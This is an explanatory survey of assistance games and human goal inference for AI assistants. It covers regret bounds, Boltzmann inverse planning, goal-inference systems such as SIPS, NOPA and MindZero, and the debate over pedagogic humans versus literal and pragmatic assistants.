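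The assistant and the human could also take turns learning a best response to each other, starting with the assistant. Because both want to increase the same total reward, an exact best response never lowers it. In a small game about making paperclips and staples, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that the human can gain by adapting to an assistant that has already adapted to the human's first policy.

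But the process can get stuck if the assistant always builds a tower and the human always raises the left hand. The human then gains nothing by raising the other hand, and the assistant learns nothing by watching. Neither can improve the score alone, so they stay at half a point per game when they could get one.

### Learning over many rounds

If the players can't agree on a code beforehand, they might develop one by playing repeatedly. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues studied this case in 2026. In each of T rounds, the human sees a goal and makes one move. The assistant sees the move and makes one of its own, and both receive a reward between 0 and 1. The goal may change every round, but the whole sequence is fixed before play starts. Unlike in the 2016 definition, the assistant sees the reward. Nothing carries over between rounds except what the players have learned, so the game is much simpler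 than building a house.

They measure success by *assistance regret*:

regret = α × (the total of the best fixed pair of policies) − (the total the players actually got)

The best pair, chosen with hindsight, is the one that would have earned the most over the whole sequence of goals. Its score is multiplied by α, a number between 0 and 1, to make the comparison more lenient. The main theorems use α = 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63. If the best pair would have earned 8,000 points in 10,000 rounds, the players are compared with 5,057 points, so a team that earned 5,000 has a regret of 57.

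With suitable algorithms for both players, regret over T rounds grows no faster than T^(3/4), ignoring logarithms and factors that depend on the number of actions. If the players share a code from the start, the rate improves to T^(1/2), which no algorithm can improve on by more than logarithmic factors. In both cases, average regret per round goes to zero as play continues. At 10,000 rounds, T^(3/4) is 1,000 and T^(1/2) is 100, or 0.1 and 0.01 points per round. The running time grows polynomially with the numbers of goals and actions, even though 5 actions each and 10 goals give 5^15, or about 30 billion, pairs of policies.

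The factors left out are large. If each player has five actions and the bounds' unstated constant is one, the T^(3/4) guarantee falls below one point per round only after roughly 200 billion rounds, and the T^(1/2) guarantee after about 80 million. Until then the guarantees are uninformative, because no round can score more than one point. They describe the worst case, and real play could go much better. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues note that the dependence on the number of actions may be looser than necessary.

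The factor 1 − 1/e comes from the limited number of signals. Suppose the human can only press one of 20 buttons, and the assistant can pack any of 50 lunchboxes, each of which suits some moods and not others. However the players assign the buttons, they can use at most 20 of the boxes. They need the 20 that together suit the most moods, and there are about 47 trillion ways to choose 20 boxes from 50. This is known as the maximum coverage problem. Uriel Feige proved in 1998 that no efficient method can guarantee more than a fraction 1 − 1/e of the best possible coverage, unless P = NP.

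Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that an efficient learning algorithm with a better factor would also solve such coverage problems, so none can exist unless RP = NP, meaning that fast randomised algorithms could solve every problem in the class NP. The same comparison also gives a positive result. A lunchbox adds less to a large selection than to a small one, and efficient methods for problems with such diminishing returns can reach 1 − 1/e. As in the kitchen, searching over the assistant's responses is enough, because they determine the human's best move for each goal.

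The condition that the goals are settled in advance is essential. If an opponent could choose each goal after watching the earlier rounds, they could always pick one that the players were likely to get wrong. With 10 goals and 9 human actions, the players would fall at least 0.4 points per round short of the best pair's full score, however long they played. Real goals also depend on what happened before, since a person who has just received a bad lunch may want something else tomorrow. The theorems don't cover this milder case, where the person isn't trying to defeat the assistant.

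### What the human would have to do

The assistant's half of the algorithm runs a standard learning method separately for each human action, and requires only the assistant's own actions and the rewards it receives.

Before each round, the human has to run an optimisation algorithm on all the goals so far. This requires the complete list of possible goals and the reward for every combination of moves. The algorithm produces a policy for each player, and the human follows their own even though the assistant may still be far from following the other. The human must also change policy rarely, because the assistant has to catch up after every change. In the worst case, the number of changes grows roughly with √T, and the time the assistant spends catching up raises the regret from T^(1/2) to T^(3/4).

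With the shared code, the assistant catches up faster, but the human has to behave even more strangely. Before play, the two sides agree on a random string of actions. Whenever the policy changes, the human stops working on the task, plays the string as an alert and then spells out the assistant's new policy move by move. If each side has five actions and the game lasts 10,000 rounds, the alert takes 12 moves and the policy another 5.

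No person would play like this, and the theorems don't show what happens when the human behaves as people do. They do show that two separate learners can in principle reach a good joint policy without a common language. A person could leave the calculations to a computer program, but someone would have to enter the goal every round, and the program could then just pass it on to the assistant.

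## Inferring the goal from a partner's actions

People place a block or walk to a cabinet because the task calls for it, not as a prearranged signal of what they want, so the assistant has to infer the goal from these ordinary actions. The standard method is *inverse planning*, in which the assistant looks for the goal that would make the observed actions sensible. Cognitive scientists developed it as a model of theory of mind, the ability to attribute goals and beliefs to others and use them to predict behaviour.

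### From an action to a belief

An ordinary planner takes a goal and works out what to do. Inverse planning uses such a planner to reason from actions back to goals:

1. List the goals the person might have and give each a starting probability.
2. For each goal, plan as if it were the true one, and calculate how good every available action would be.
3. Convert these values into the probability that a person with that goal would take each action.
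4. When the person acts, update the probability of each goal by Bayes' rule.

The assistant repeats the last three steps for every new action. Step 3 needs a model of how people choose, and the usual one is the *Boltzmann model*:

P(a ∣ s, θ) = exp(β Q(s, a; θ)) / Σ over a′ of exp(β Q(s, a′; θ))

Q(s, a; θ) is the total reward a person with goal θ can expect from taking action a in state s and acting well afterward. The parameter β sets how reliably they pick better actions. At β = 0 they choose at random, so their actions give no information about the goal, while at a very high β they almost always take the best action. The dog in the ghost hunt used this model with β fixed at 1.

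After t steps, the assistant's belief is

P(θ ∣ everything seen so far) ∝ P(θ) × P(a₁ ∣ s₁, θ) × … × P(a_t ∣ s_t, θ)

Both formulas treat a move as plain work on the task, and not as a deliberate signal to the assistant.

Suppose a person wants either a blue gem to the north or a red gem to the south, and the assistant considers the two equally likely. A step towards the gem they want is worth 1 more than a step away from it. With β = 2, a person who wants the blue gem steps north with probability e² / (e² + 1), or 0.88, and a person who wants the red one does so with probability 0.12. After one step north, the assistant's belief in the blue gem is therefore 0.88, and after two it is 0.98. With β = 0.5, the belief rises only to 0.62 after one step and 0.73 after two.

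| Assumed β | Belief after one step | After two steps | Steps needed to pass 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 6 |

Each step north multiplies the odds of blue against red by e^β, which is 7.4 in the first case and 1.6 in the second. A step south divides them by the same number.

### Assuming the wrong β

Which of these beliefs is right depends on the person. If the person's true β is 0.5, they step the wrong way 38% of the time, and in one game out of seven their first two steps both lead towards the wrong gem. After those two steps, an assistant that assumes β = 2 is 98% sure of the wrong goal. If the person's β is 2 and the assistant assumes 0.5, it waits for six steps in the same direction to reach a confidence that two would have justified. In a short game, it may never start helping.

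Researchers can estimate β from recordings of people whose goals they know. *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (2026) describes a system that infers which target someone is steering a cursor toward. Its designers tuned the model on 1,968 labelled cursor paths and tested it on 194 others. It picked the right target 74.6% of the time after a quarter of the path, 91.2% after half and 98.7% after three quarters. Even a well-tuned model was wrong about a quarter of the time at the earliest of these points, when help would have saved the most effort.

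A cruder safeguard is to limit how sure the assistant can become. In *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*, Fu, Xu and colleagues (2026) capped the probability of any single goal at 0.95 for a real robot arm that a person steers with a joystick. Without a cap, an assistant with β = 2 that had seen ten steps north would need to see ten steps south to become undecided again. With the cap, two steps south bring its belief in the blue gem down to 0.26. The cap protects against a wrong β and helps when the person changes their mind.

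### People who don't plan to the end

A person who hasn't thought far enough ahead may follow a bad plan for many steps without hesitating. The Boltzmann model doesn't account for this at any value of β, because it assumes that people know exactly how good every action is and sometimes fail to choose the best one.

*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) examines planning mistakes in a one-player version of Doors, Keys and Gems with three gems. In one recording, the player goes back for a second key after finding that the way to the blue gem has two locked doors. In another, the player uses their only key to get closer to the gem and then can't reach it.

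The model puts the randomness in the planning instead of the actions. The simulated player draws a random search budget, the number of situations it will examine. It then searches for a route, usually looking first at situations that seem easy to reach and close to the goal. When the budget runs out, it follows the route to a promising spot and plans again from there. A player with a small budget may stop searching before it notices a second door.

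The observer now has to consider possible plans as well as possible goals, and there are too many plans to list. The researchers' program, Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS), keeps a sample of guesses, each consisting of a goal and a partial plan. It gives more weight to guesses that match the player's actions, and extends a plan only when the player has reached the end of it. This saves a lot of computation because the program doesn't have to solve the whole maze for every gem in advance.

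In a pilot study, eight people watched ten recordings, six of them with detours or failures, and judged every six steps how likely each gem was to be the player's goal. SIPS's estimates had a correlation of 0.89 with the average human judgment. The correlation was only 0.51 for a program based on the Boltzmann model, although the researchers had let it use the complete recordings beforehand to decide which parts of the maze to work on. When the player turned back for the second key, people and SIPS both switched to the blue gem. The Boltzmann program stayed with the yellow one because it treats walking somewhere and back as fairly ordinary noise.

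The researchers measured accuracy as well as agreement with human observers. SIPS picked the right gem 74% of the time after a quarter of the recording, and was no better after half or three quarters. The Boltzmann program with advance access started at 44% and ended at 80%. Without that access, it never did better than chance and took an average of 154 seconds per step, compared with less than one second for SIPS. An assistant benefits most from early accuracy, which favours SIPS.

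However, the test recordings came from the same kind of simulated planner that SIPS assumes. A fairer test used recordings of five real players. Three quarters of the way through, SIPS identified the right gem 79% of the time for real players and 73% for simulated ones. In a second game, where players spelled words with blocks, it identified the right word 73% of the time for real players and 87% for simulated ones. Five players is a small sample, but the model doesn't seem to depend on people planning exactly as it assumes.

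An assistant that knows the goal and recognises a failing plan could step in early enough to prevent the failure. In *HelpMeOut* (2026), a benchmark of household tasks with errors based on findings in neuropsychology, purpose-built monitors and leading language models could often tell that something had gone wrong, especially after the task had ended. They rarely noticed an error as it happened or identified the step where it occurred. They did little better than guessing when spotting the error required knowing which object or tool the task called for.

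### Goal sets too large to list

Planning separately for every goal is easy with three gems but slow with the 661 household goals that Puig and colleagues used. Their assistant, NOPA, suggests goals with a neural network, then uses inverse planning to discard the bad ones.

NOPA infers the person's goal with a network trained on 6,000 episodes in which a program did chores alone. The network receives only the apartment's starting and current states, because the steps in between look different once an assistant is moving things too. It draws 20 possible goals, and a planner predicts the person's next 15 steps for each. NOPA then discards any goal whose predicted plan doesn't include what the person actually does. When no goals are left, or the 15 steps are over, the network draws 20 new ones. This is a coarse form of Bayes' rule in which an action is either possible or impossible under each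 goal. One odd step can eliminate the true goal, although the next draw may bring it back.

In one episode, the person was setting the kitchen table for three. They first walked towards the dishwasher, so NOPA dropped the guesses about apples and salmon, which were elsewhere. When the person took a fork at step 8, NOPA inferred that at least one person would be eating at a table, and on the next step it set off to fetch a plate. It identified which table only at step 10, when the person walked towards the one in the kitchen.

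An oracle assistant, which was told the true goal, achieved a speedup of 1.29, equivalent to finishing a 100-step chore in about 44 steps. NOPA had the highest speedup of the assistants that had to infer the goal. It did worse with random goals in place of the network's suggestions, and also without inverse planning. An assistant that acted only on the network's most probable goal also did worse than NOPA. The gap grew when the network had learned from just 300 episodes, so keeping several guesses matters more when the guesses are poor.

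Ten people then replaced the simulated person. The three assistants they tried ranked in the same order as before, and NOPA's speedup with people did not differ significantly from its speedup with the simulated person. But with only ten test episodes, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

NOPA's network can suggest only kinds of goals that appeared in its training. Fu and colleagues instead use a language model to propose goals, such as opening the oven, from a description of the scene. Their program groups proposals that mean the same thing and keeps collecting more until no more than 5% of them have come up only once. The language model proposes a new set as the scene changes.

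Their robot also checks whether any goal on the list fits. Bayes' rule alone can't do this, because the probabilities always add up to one, even if the true goal is missing. If the joystick movements point away from what every listed goal would require, the robot stops helping, and the language model takes this into account in its next proposals. In a study with 12 people, participants using the system were about as fast and successful as when they steered without help, but they spent less time on the joystick, and 11 of the 12 preferred the system. Participants said that a rival system, which committed to one guess at a time, "kept interrupting by predicting the wrong goal".

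### Leaving the arithmetic to Bayes' rule

In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025) tested whether a language model that can propose goals should also judge them. In their scenario, a person walks past an open Chinese restaurant until they can see that a Japanese one is closed, then goes back and eats at the Chinese one. The sensible conclusion is that they like Japanese food best and Chinese food second.

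GPT-4o, a model from 2024, gave this explanation a probability of only 1.2% when the researchers asked it to judge 20 possible explanations directly. In the other version, the same model estimated how likely each action was under each explanation, and the program applied Bayes' rule to those estimates, which raised the probability to 48.4%. Other prompting methods increased the probability assigned to the person simply preferring Chinese food, which they ended up eating.

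*AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) automated more of the process. Its language model also selects which factors to include in the explanation, such as what the person has seen or falsely believes, and adds one only if it makes the answer sufficiently more certain. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) compared two possible goals by adding up the evidence from each action, much as each step north in the gem example adds β to the logarithm of the odds. The system correctly answered 81.3% of questions about a person searching an apartment, compared with 93.0% for people.

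These systems answer questions about a recording, so they don't need to work in real time. But an assistant has to update its belief while the person keeps moving, and calling a large language model for every goal and action is slow.

### Learning without recorded goals

A faster alternative is to train a model to produce the belief directly. NOPA's network could learn from examples because the simulator had recorded each episode's goal, but in a real home, nobody records what people are trying to do at every moment. In *MindZero*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained small language models using only people's actions.

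The model sees the actions so far and produces several possible goals, each with a probability q. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the model to increase this reward:

reward = Σ qᵢ × [log P(actions ∣ goal i) + log P(goal i)] − Σ qᵢ × log qᵢ

The first term rewards goals that make the actions likely, and the second rewards goals that were plausible beforehand. The last term, the entropy, rewards spreading the probability over several goals. For a fixed list of different goals, the reward is highest when the probabilities are those given by Bayes' rule. After one step north in the gem example with β = 2, the reward is −0.69 for a belief of 0.88 in the blue gem, −0.82 for certainty, and −1.13 for a belief of 0.5. The model therefore learns to give the result of inverse planning without doing that planning during play.

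In the household game, a much larger language model, Qwen3-235B, scored both the actions and the plausibility of the goals during training. Without the plausibility score, a model could do well by listing every object in the apartment as part of the goal, since almost any action would then make sense.

The researchers tested the trained models with NOPA's method of choosing helpful actions. They reported speedups as percentages, so 19.1% corresponds to 0.19 on NOPA's scale.

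| Source of the goal guesses | Speedup in the household game |
|---|---|
| Random goal | −2.2% |
| Qwen3-4B without MindZero training | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.3% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 17.7% |
| Qwen3-4B with MindZero training | 19.1% |
| The same, without the plausibility score | 17.0% |
| The same, with only one goal at a time | 10.3% |
| The same, without the entropy term | 5.2% |

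The small model ended up more helpful than the large one that had scored its guesses. Uncertainty was again essential, because the speedup fell most when the researchers removed the entropy term or allowed only one guess. The method worked less well on another small model, Llama-3.2-3B, which improved only from 2.3% to 4.3%. That model couldn't write its guesses in the required format, so the researchers first had it imitate another model's answers, and it seems to have learned their poor quality along with their format. GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Flash had to answer without extended reasoning, and newer models have since overtaken both.

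In a study with 12 students, the average speedup was 19.7% with the trained model, 2.6% with the untrained one and 23.4% with Gemini-3-Flash. The difference between the trained model and Gemini was not statistically significant, but the averages cover only four chores. The untrained model slowed people down on two of them.

The figures can't be compared with the oracle's 1.29 in the NOPA study because the test episodes and conditions differed. Zhang, Lu and colleagues didn't include an oracle, so it is unclear how much of the possible help their assistant provided.

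Another experiment used a grid game in which a person brings two of eight coloured objects together. The trained models achieved speedups of 23.0% and 24.5%, while GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Flash achieved no speedup. Those two models changed their guesses so often that the assistant kept turning around and never picked anything up before the game ended. However, the comparison favours the trained models, because only their prompt explained that the person always fetches the nearer object first.

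### Joining a team with an unknown reward

Sometimes the goal is a balance between aims. A squad in the strategy game StarCraft may fight cautiously to keep its own units alive, aggressively to do as much damage as possible, or anywhere in between. In *Learning to Collaborate with Unknown Agents in the Absence of Reward*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used an approach called STUN ("synergistic teaming with unknown agents") to build agents that join such a squad without being told how it weighs these aims. Here the reward parameters θ are the weights on the different aims.

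Before the game, the researchers choose many weightings at random, train simulated squads on them and record how each squad plays. They also train the joining agents to play well under any weighting they are given. When the agents meet an unknown squad, they compare its moves with the recordings. The estimated probability of a move under a weighting θ is

P(move ∣ θ) ∝ Σ over recordings j of [similarity of the move to recording j] × [closeness of θ to the weighting in j]

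where the closeness values are rescaled to add up to one. If cautious squads often retreated in similar situations, a retreat makes a cautious weighting more probable. The agents combine these estimates with Bayes' rule, as in ordinary inverse planning, but don't have to plan for any candidate during the game.

The agents then act on an average over the possible rewards, weighted by probability, because acting on only the most probable one can lead to bad choices. Suppose the squad is aggressive with probability 0.6 and cautious with probability 0.4, and that a charge is worth 1 point to an aggressive squad and −3 to a cautious one. An agent that considers only the most probable reward will charge, even though the charge is worth 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points on average.

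Zhang, Zhou and colleagues prove that learning from the inferred rewards leads to an optimal policy if the reward estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average. Their argument that it is unbiased relies on a result that assumes unlimited recordings and observations, so it doesn't guarantee a good estimate in the first minutes with a new partner, when an assistant needs one most.

On one StarCraft map, the researchers paired their agents with 11 kinds of partner. The agents did better than every alternative with nine of the 11, and scored about 99 on a scale where 100 is the best result any tested agent achieved with each partner. Agents that always fought aggressively scored 88.7, and the best agent trained on many reward weightings without inferring its partner's weighting scored 77.1. In a simpler chase game, the partners changed their aims every 20 rounds, and the agents needed 5 to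 10 rounds to adjust. All the partners were programs, and some had been trained on the same kinds of reward that the agents considered. The results are therefore little guide to how the agents would do with people, whose aims may not be among those the agents consider.

### When several goals fit the same behaviour

Even unlimited observation may not reveal a unique reward. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out in 2000 that inverse reinforcement learning has infinitely many solutions. The simplest is a reward of zero for everything, under which any behaviour is optimal. The Boltzmann model rules out this zero reward if the person clearly prefers some actions, but doubling all rewards and halving β leaves the probability of every action unchanged. The assistant therefore can't tell whether a person cares a lot but chooses carelessly, or cares less and chooses carefully.

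Different goals can also begin with the same actions. Someone who has put one plate on the table may be setting it for two or for three. Behaviour also depends on both what people believe and what they want. Someone who walks back to a Chinese restaurant may prefer it, or may have found another restaurant closed.

An assistant can help without knowing its partner's exact goal if the same action is best under every goal that remains possible. For example, it can start digging a foundation before it knows which building its partner wants. Similarly, doubling every reward doesn't change which of two dishes a person prefers. The scale of the rewards does matter if the assistant has to weigh them against something measured separately, such as the disruption of asking the person a question.

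Ambiguity about a person's goal can be harmless in one situation and cause a mistake in the next. If a person goes to a Chinese restaurant while the Japanese one is closed, they may prefer Chinese food, or they may have wanted Japanese food and settled for Chinese. An assistant can reserve a table at the Chinese restaurant without knowing which is true while the Japanese one is closed. If the Japanese restaurant is open the next day, the two explanations call for different reservations.

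## Acting so as to be understood: teaching the goal through play

When several goals could explain the same behaviour, a *pedagogic* human helps the assistant infer the right one. They choose an action that would make little sense under any other goal, even if it isn't the quickest way to get the work done. A *literal* assistant doesn't expect this and interprets every action as if the human were working alone.

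### Paperclips and staples

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a small game to show that a person who plays as if alone can be a poor teacher. The human first makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The assistant sees them and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ points and a staple 1 − θ. Only the human knows θ, which is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1.

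A human who thinks only about their own two items makes two paperclips if θ is above 0.5, two staples if it is below, and one of each only if it is exactly 0.5. The assistant does best by acting on the average of the θ values that fit what it saw. After two paperclips that average is 0.75, so the assistant makes 90 more paperclips, which are worth 67.5 points on average. Making 50 of each item would be worth 50 points whatever θ is.

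Suppose θ is 0.49. The lone human makes two staples, worth 1.02 points, and the assistant adds 90 staples worth 45.9, for a total of 46.9. If the human makes one of each instead, they earn only 1 point, but the assistant concludes that the two items are equally valuable and makes 50 of each, for a total of 51. The human has given up 0.02 points on the first move to gain 4.1 on the second.

Two paperclips give a total of 92θ, two staples give 92(1 − θ), and one of each gives 51, so one of each is best when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.446 and 0.554. If the human follows this rule, the assistant's old responses are still best, so neither player can gain by changing policy.

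Averaged over all values of θ, the team earns 69 points if the human plays as if alone and 69.27 if the human teaches. The gain is tiny because the signal is useful for only 11% of the possible goals. A human who overused the signal, making one of each for the whole middle third of the range, would lower the average to 68.1. The example proves that playing as if alone isn't always optimal, but it gives little indication of how much teaching is worth in other games. The assistant doesn't have to expect teaching here, since a literal assistant already responds correctly to each signal.

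### Instructive demonstrations

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tried teaching in a navigation game. For the first half of the game, a simulated human steers a robot around a grid while the robot learns. The robot then starts again from a random square and acts alone. Reward spreads out from 3 or 10 points on the map. Both players know where these points are, but only the human knows θ, which sets how good or bad each one is.

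An expert who ignores the robot's need to learn goes straight to the best spot and stays there. The robot learns where that spot is and little else. The instructive human instead chooses the path τ with the highest value of

φ(τ)·θ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

Here φ(τ) records how much time the path spends near each point, and φ_θ is what the robot would expect to see on average from someone with goal θ. The first term is the reward along the path, and the second is a penalty, weighted by η, for misleading the robot. In one example with two good areas, the expert visited only the better one, while the instructive human visited both.

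Across 500 random values of θ, the instructive demonstrations did better than the other kind on every measure (F > 962, p < .0001), including how much reward the robot lost by acting on its own estimate instead of the true θ. They worked best when the robot assumed a moderately reliable demonstrator. A robot that expects perfect demonstrations learns less, because many goals share the same perfect path and the human has no way to show which one is meant.

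### How people teach

The navigation experiment had no human participants, but people do seem to change their behaviour in similar ways. In *Showing versus Doing* (which first appeared in 2016), Ho, Littman and colleagues (2026) asked some people to do a task and others to show it to a partner. In one experiment, the goal was one of three squares on a grid. For two of these squares, one route made the goal clearer than the other. People who were showing the task took the clearer route an average of 1.82 times out of 3, compared with 1.05 for people who were just doing it.

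A second experiment used orange, purple and cyan tiles. Each colour was either safe or lost the player two points, which made eight possible reward functions. People doing the task took efficient routes to the goal, while people showing it made detours across several safe colours and sometimes walked back and forth between them. The showing group revisited tiles 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times for the group doing the task, yet both won about the same number of points. A standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm recovered the rewards better from the showing group, even though it does not account for teaching. However, the showing group believed they were teaching another person whose performance would earn them a bonus, and they got no reaction while teaching.

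### Reading an action as a lesson

An assistant that expects to be taught can get more out of the same action. Such an assistant is called *pragmatic*, after the branch of linguistics that studies how listeners work out what a speaker means beyond the literal words. The difficulty is that the reasoning goes in a circle. The human's best action depends on how the assistant will interpret it, and the right interpretation depends on how the human chooses. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, looked for a pair of policies in which each fits the other. Their human follows a Boltzmann model, but with the assistant's belief b included in the value of each action:

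P(a^H ∣ s, b, a^R, θ) ∝ exp(β Q(s, b, a^H, a^R; θ))

An action that corrects a wrong belief has a higher Q because the assistant will be more useful afterwards.

Fisac and colleagues calculated how often a simulated pair would cook the right one of four recipes:

| Simulated human | Lone human, literal assistant | Pedagogic human, pragmatic assistant |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
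| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Always picks the best action | 71% | 100% |

Malik and colleagues found that a human can signal their goal even by doing nothing. In their simulated kitchen, the assistant starts by adding meat, which both the sandwich and the soup need. A human who wants soup then adds tomatoes, while one who wants a sandwich waits, because bread goes into both dishes and adding it would leave the assistant unsure. A literal assistant would have no good explanation for the wait, but a pragmatic one infers that the human would have added tomatoes if they had wanted soup.

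These results depend on the human acting in a way that teaches the goal. In Malik and colleagues' simulations with four recipes, human-AI pairs succeeded more than 90% of the time when the human was pedagogic in this sense. When the human played as if alone, pairs succeeded about 70% of the time if the human was perfectly rational and about 40% if not.

The same researchers ran a small pilot in which 12 people each cooked with a pragmatic and a literal assistant. The pragmatic assistant was only marginally more successful overall (p = 0.08), and clearly better only when there were five possible recipes. Ten of the 12 people preferred it. The experimenters had told participants which assistant expected teaching, which real users often wouldn't know. However, many participants said they behaved the same way with both.

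### The ceiling on literal reading

Fisac returned to the problem in 2026 with Elle Lazarski in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*. In their game with the stack of two blocks, the *low shape* has both new blocks at the side and the *tall shape* has one of them on top. The human places the first block and the assistant the second. Each correct block adds a point and each wrong one subtracts a point.

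They build up the players' reasoning in four levels:

1. The lone human works towards the shape and ignores the assistant. If two moves are equally good, they pick one at random.
2. The literal assistant assumes that it is watching a lone human.
3. The pedagogic human predicts how a literal assistant would respond to each move, and picks the move with the best joint result.
4. The pragmatic assistant assumes that it is watching a pedagogic human.

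Let b be the literal assistant's starting probability for the low shape, and suppose that the human puts a block at the side. A lone human who wants the low shape always does this. One who wants the tall shape does it half the time, since they can place their two blocks in either order. By Bayes' rule,

P(low ∣ side) = b / (b + ½(1 − b)) = 2b / (1 + b)

This is an upper limit on the assistant's belief, because the calculation assumes a human who never makes a mistake. If b is 0.1, the belief in the low shape rises to at most 0.18.

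The assistant then completes whichever shape it thinks more likely. It completes the low one only if 2b / (1 + b) > 1/2, that is, if b > 1/3. Below that, a human who wants the low shape has no way to get it. If the human puts a block at the side, the assistant puts one on top, which makes the tall shape. The human's only other move is to put a block on top, which fits only the tall shape, so the assistant completes that one too.

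The trap is hard to escape partly because the game is so short. Placing a block at the side doubles the odds that a literal assistant assigns to the low shape. In a longer game with more moves that were equally informative, four of them would raise a starting belief of 0.1 above one half. The assistant would learn slowly, but the human could still teach it the goal.

### When one round of reasoning is enough

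The pedagogic human avoids the trap by considering the mistakes a literal assistant might make. Someone who wants the tall shape can start at the side or on top, and a literal assistant that never made mistakes would complete the shape either way. But an assistant that sometimes picks the worse action does so more often when it is less sure of the goal. With b = 0.1 and β = 1 for the imagined assistant, starting on top earns an average of 1.76 points, and starting at the side earns 1.56. A pedagogic human who wants the tall shape therefore starts on top, so the pragmatic assistant can infer from a block at the side that the human wants the low shape, however unlikely that shape seemed beforehand.

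Lazarski and Fisac prove that this single round of reasoning gives an optimal pair of policies in any action-separable game, where the pedagogic human's best actions for different goals never overlap and signalling loses no points. Because the best actions don't overlap, one action reveals the goal, and because signalling loses no points, the players score as much as a team that knew the goal from the start. No pair of policies can do better. Their algorithm checks both conditions before it returns a solution. The paperclip game meets neither condition, because it has only three signals for infinitely many values of θ and the signal at θ = 0.49 loses 0.02 points.

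The paper's experiment consists of calculated beliefs for simulated players. As the human becomes more reliable, the literal assistant's belief in the low shape levels off at its ceiling, while the pragmatic assistant's belief passes one half and approaches certainty. The same happens with a starting belief of 0.01, where the literal assistant's ceiling is 0.02.

The human reliability required is less encouraging. Under the paper's formulas, with b = 0.1 and β = 1 for the imagined assistant, the pragmatic assistant's belief exceeds one half only if the human's own β is more than about 10. Such a person would choose the better of two moves nearly nine times in ten when the moves differed by 0.2 points, and would have to work out that difference by imagining the assistant's mistakes. If they imagine a more reliable assistant, the difference shrinks and the required β grows exponentially.

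### The case for a literal assistant

What happens if the assistant expects a lesson and the human isn't giving one? Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, proved that in any game with a shared score, the four possible pairs rank as follows:

1. pedagogic human, pragmatic assistant
2. pedagogic human, literal assistant
3. lone human, literal assistant
4. lone human, pragmatic assistant

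Neighbouring pairs may tie. The first pair does at least as well as the second because the pragmatic assistant is a best response to the pedagogic human. The second does at least as well as the third because the pedagogic human, by definition, does no worse than the lone human with a literal assistant. The third does at least as well as the fourth because the literal assistant is a best response to the lone human. Wrongly assuming that the human is teaching is therefore at least as harmful as failing to recognise that they are.

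The block game illustrates the ranking. With b = 0.1 and players who always choose their best action, the right shape appears this often:

| | Literal assistant | Pragmatic assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Lone human | 90% | 55% |
| Pedagogic human | 90% | 100% |

The literal assistant always builds the tall shape, which is right nine times in ten. The pragmatic assistant always builds the right shape with a pedagogic human. But half of the lone humans who want the tall shape start at the side, and the pragmatic assistant then builds the low shape.

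Milli and Dragan then tested both assistants on the coloured-tile recordings of Ho and colleagues. As the theorem predicts, the pragmatic assistant did worse with people who were just doing the task than the literal one did with people who were teaching. Surprisingly, even with people who were trying to teach, the pragmatic assistant identified the true reward function slightly less often than the literal one, although the difference wasn't significant. It did much better than the literal one when simulated humans did the teaching, so the problem was that real teachers differed from the model of a teacher.

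Part of the explanation is that not everyone who was asked to teach did so. The lone-human model better described 89.7% of the people who were just doing the task, but the pedagogic model better described only 70.0% of those asked to teach. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with that mixture, the pragmatic assistant's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal assistant's hardly changed. The pragmatic assistant was still more accurate, so real people must also have departed from the model in ways that nobody had identified.

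A model that mixed both kinds of behaviour predicted people's actions much better, but giving it to the pragmatic assistant didn't improve the assistant's guesses about the reward. Milli and Dragan argue that a model can be better at predicting actions but worse at inferring goals, and they construct an example with nine observations to show this. Their arithmetic contains an error that would reverse the conclusion, but the corrected figures (0.148 against 0.125) support it. The example also relies on the assistant treating two goals as equally likely when one is twice as common in the data. If the starting probabilities match the data, the better predictor is also better at inferring the goal.

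Later work suggests that such cases are exceptions. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proves that arbitrarily small errors in the human model can cause large errors in the inferred reward. But in its experiments, which covered several human biases and real human behaviour, the inferred reward consistently improved as the human model became more accurate. This weakens the case against building better models of teachers, but it doesn't make the 2019 pragmatic assistant any more accurate.

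### More control, for those who know how to use it

Lazarski and Fisac reply that a pragmatic assistant responds more strongly to what the human does, and so gives them more control over the result, whether or not its model of them is accurate. This is true in the block game, where a person working with the pragmatic assistant can get either shape from any starting belief, while a person working with the literal one may be unable to get the low shape.

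But control helps only people who know how to use it. A newcomer who wants the tall shape and starts at the side gets the wrong shape from an assistant that is, in theory, more controllable. The reply and the objection can both be right, because the reply is about what a person could achieve with the assistant and the objection is about what they will achieve if they behave as people do.

Whether the pragmatic assistant does better depends on how many people teach and how lopsided the starting belief, b, is. In the block game, it builds the right shape more often than the other assistant only if the share of people who teach is greater than (1 − 3b)/(1 − b), which is 78% for b = 0.1, 50% for b = 0.2 and 14% for b = 0.3. When b is 1/3 or more, the two assistants make the same moves. If 70% of people taught, as in the coloured-tile data, the pragmatic assistant would do better for starting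 beliefs between 0.13 and 1/3. The tile game is too different from the block game for this to be a forecast, but the calculation shows that neither assistant is always the safe choice.

Repeated play should favour the pragmatic assistant, though neither study tested this. A person who gets the wrong shape once can start on top the next time, whereas a person playing with the literal assistant can learn nothing that would help.

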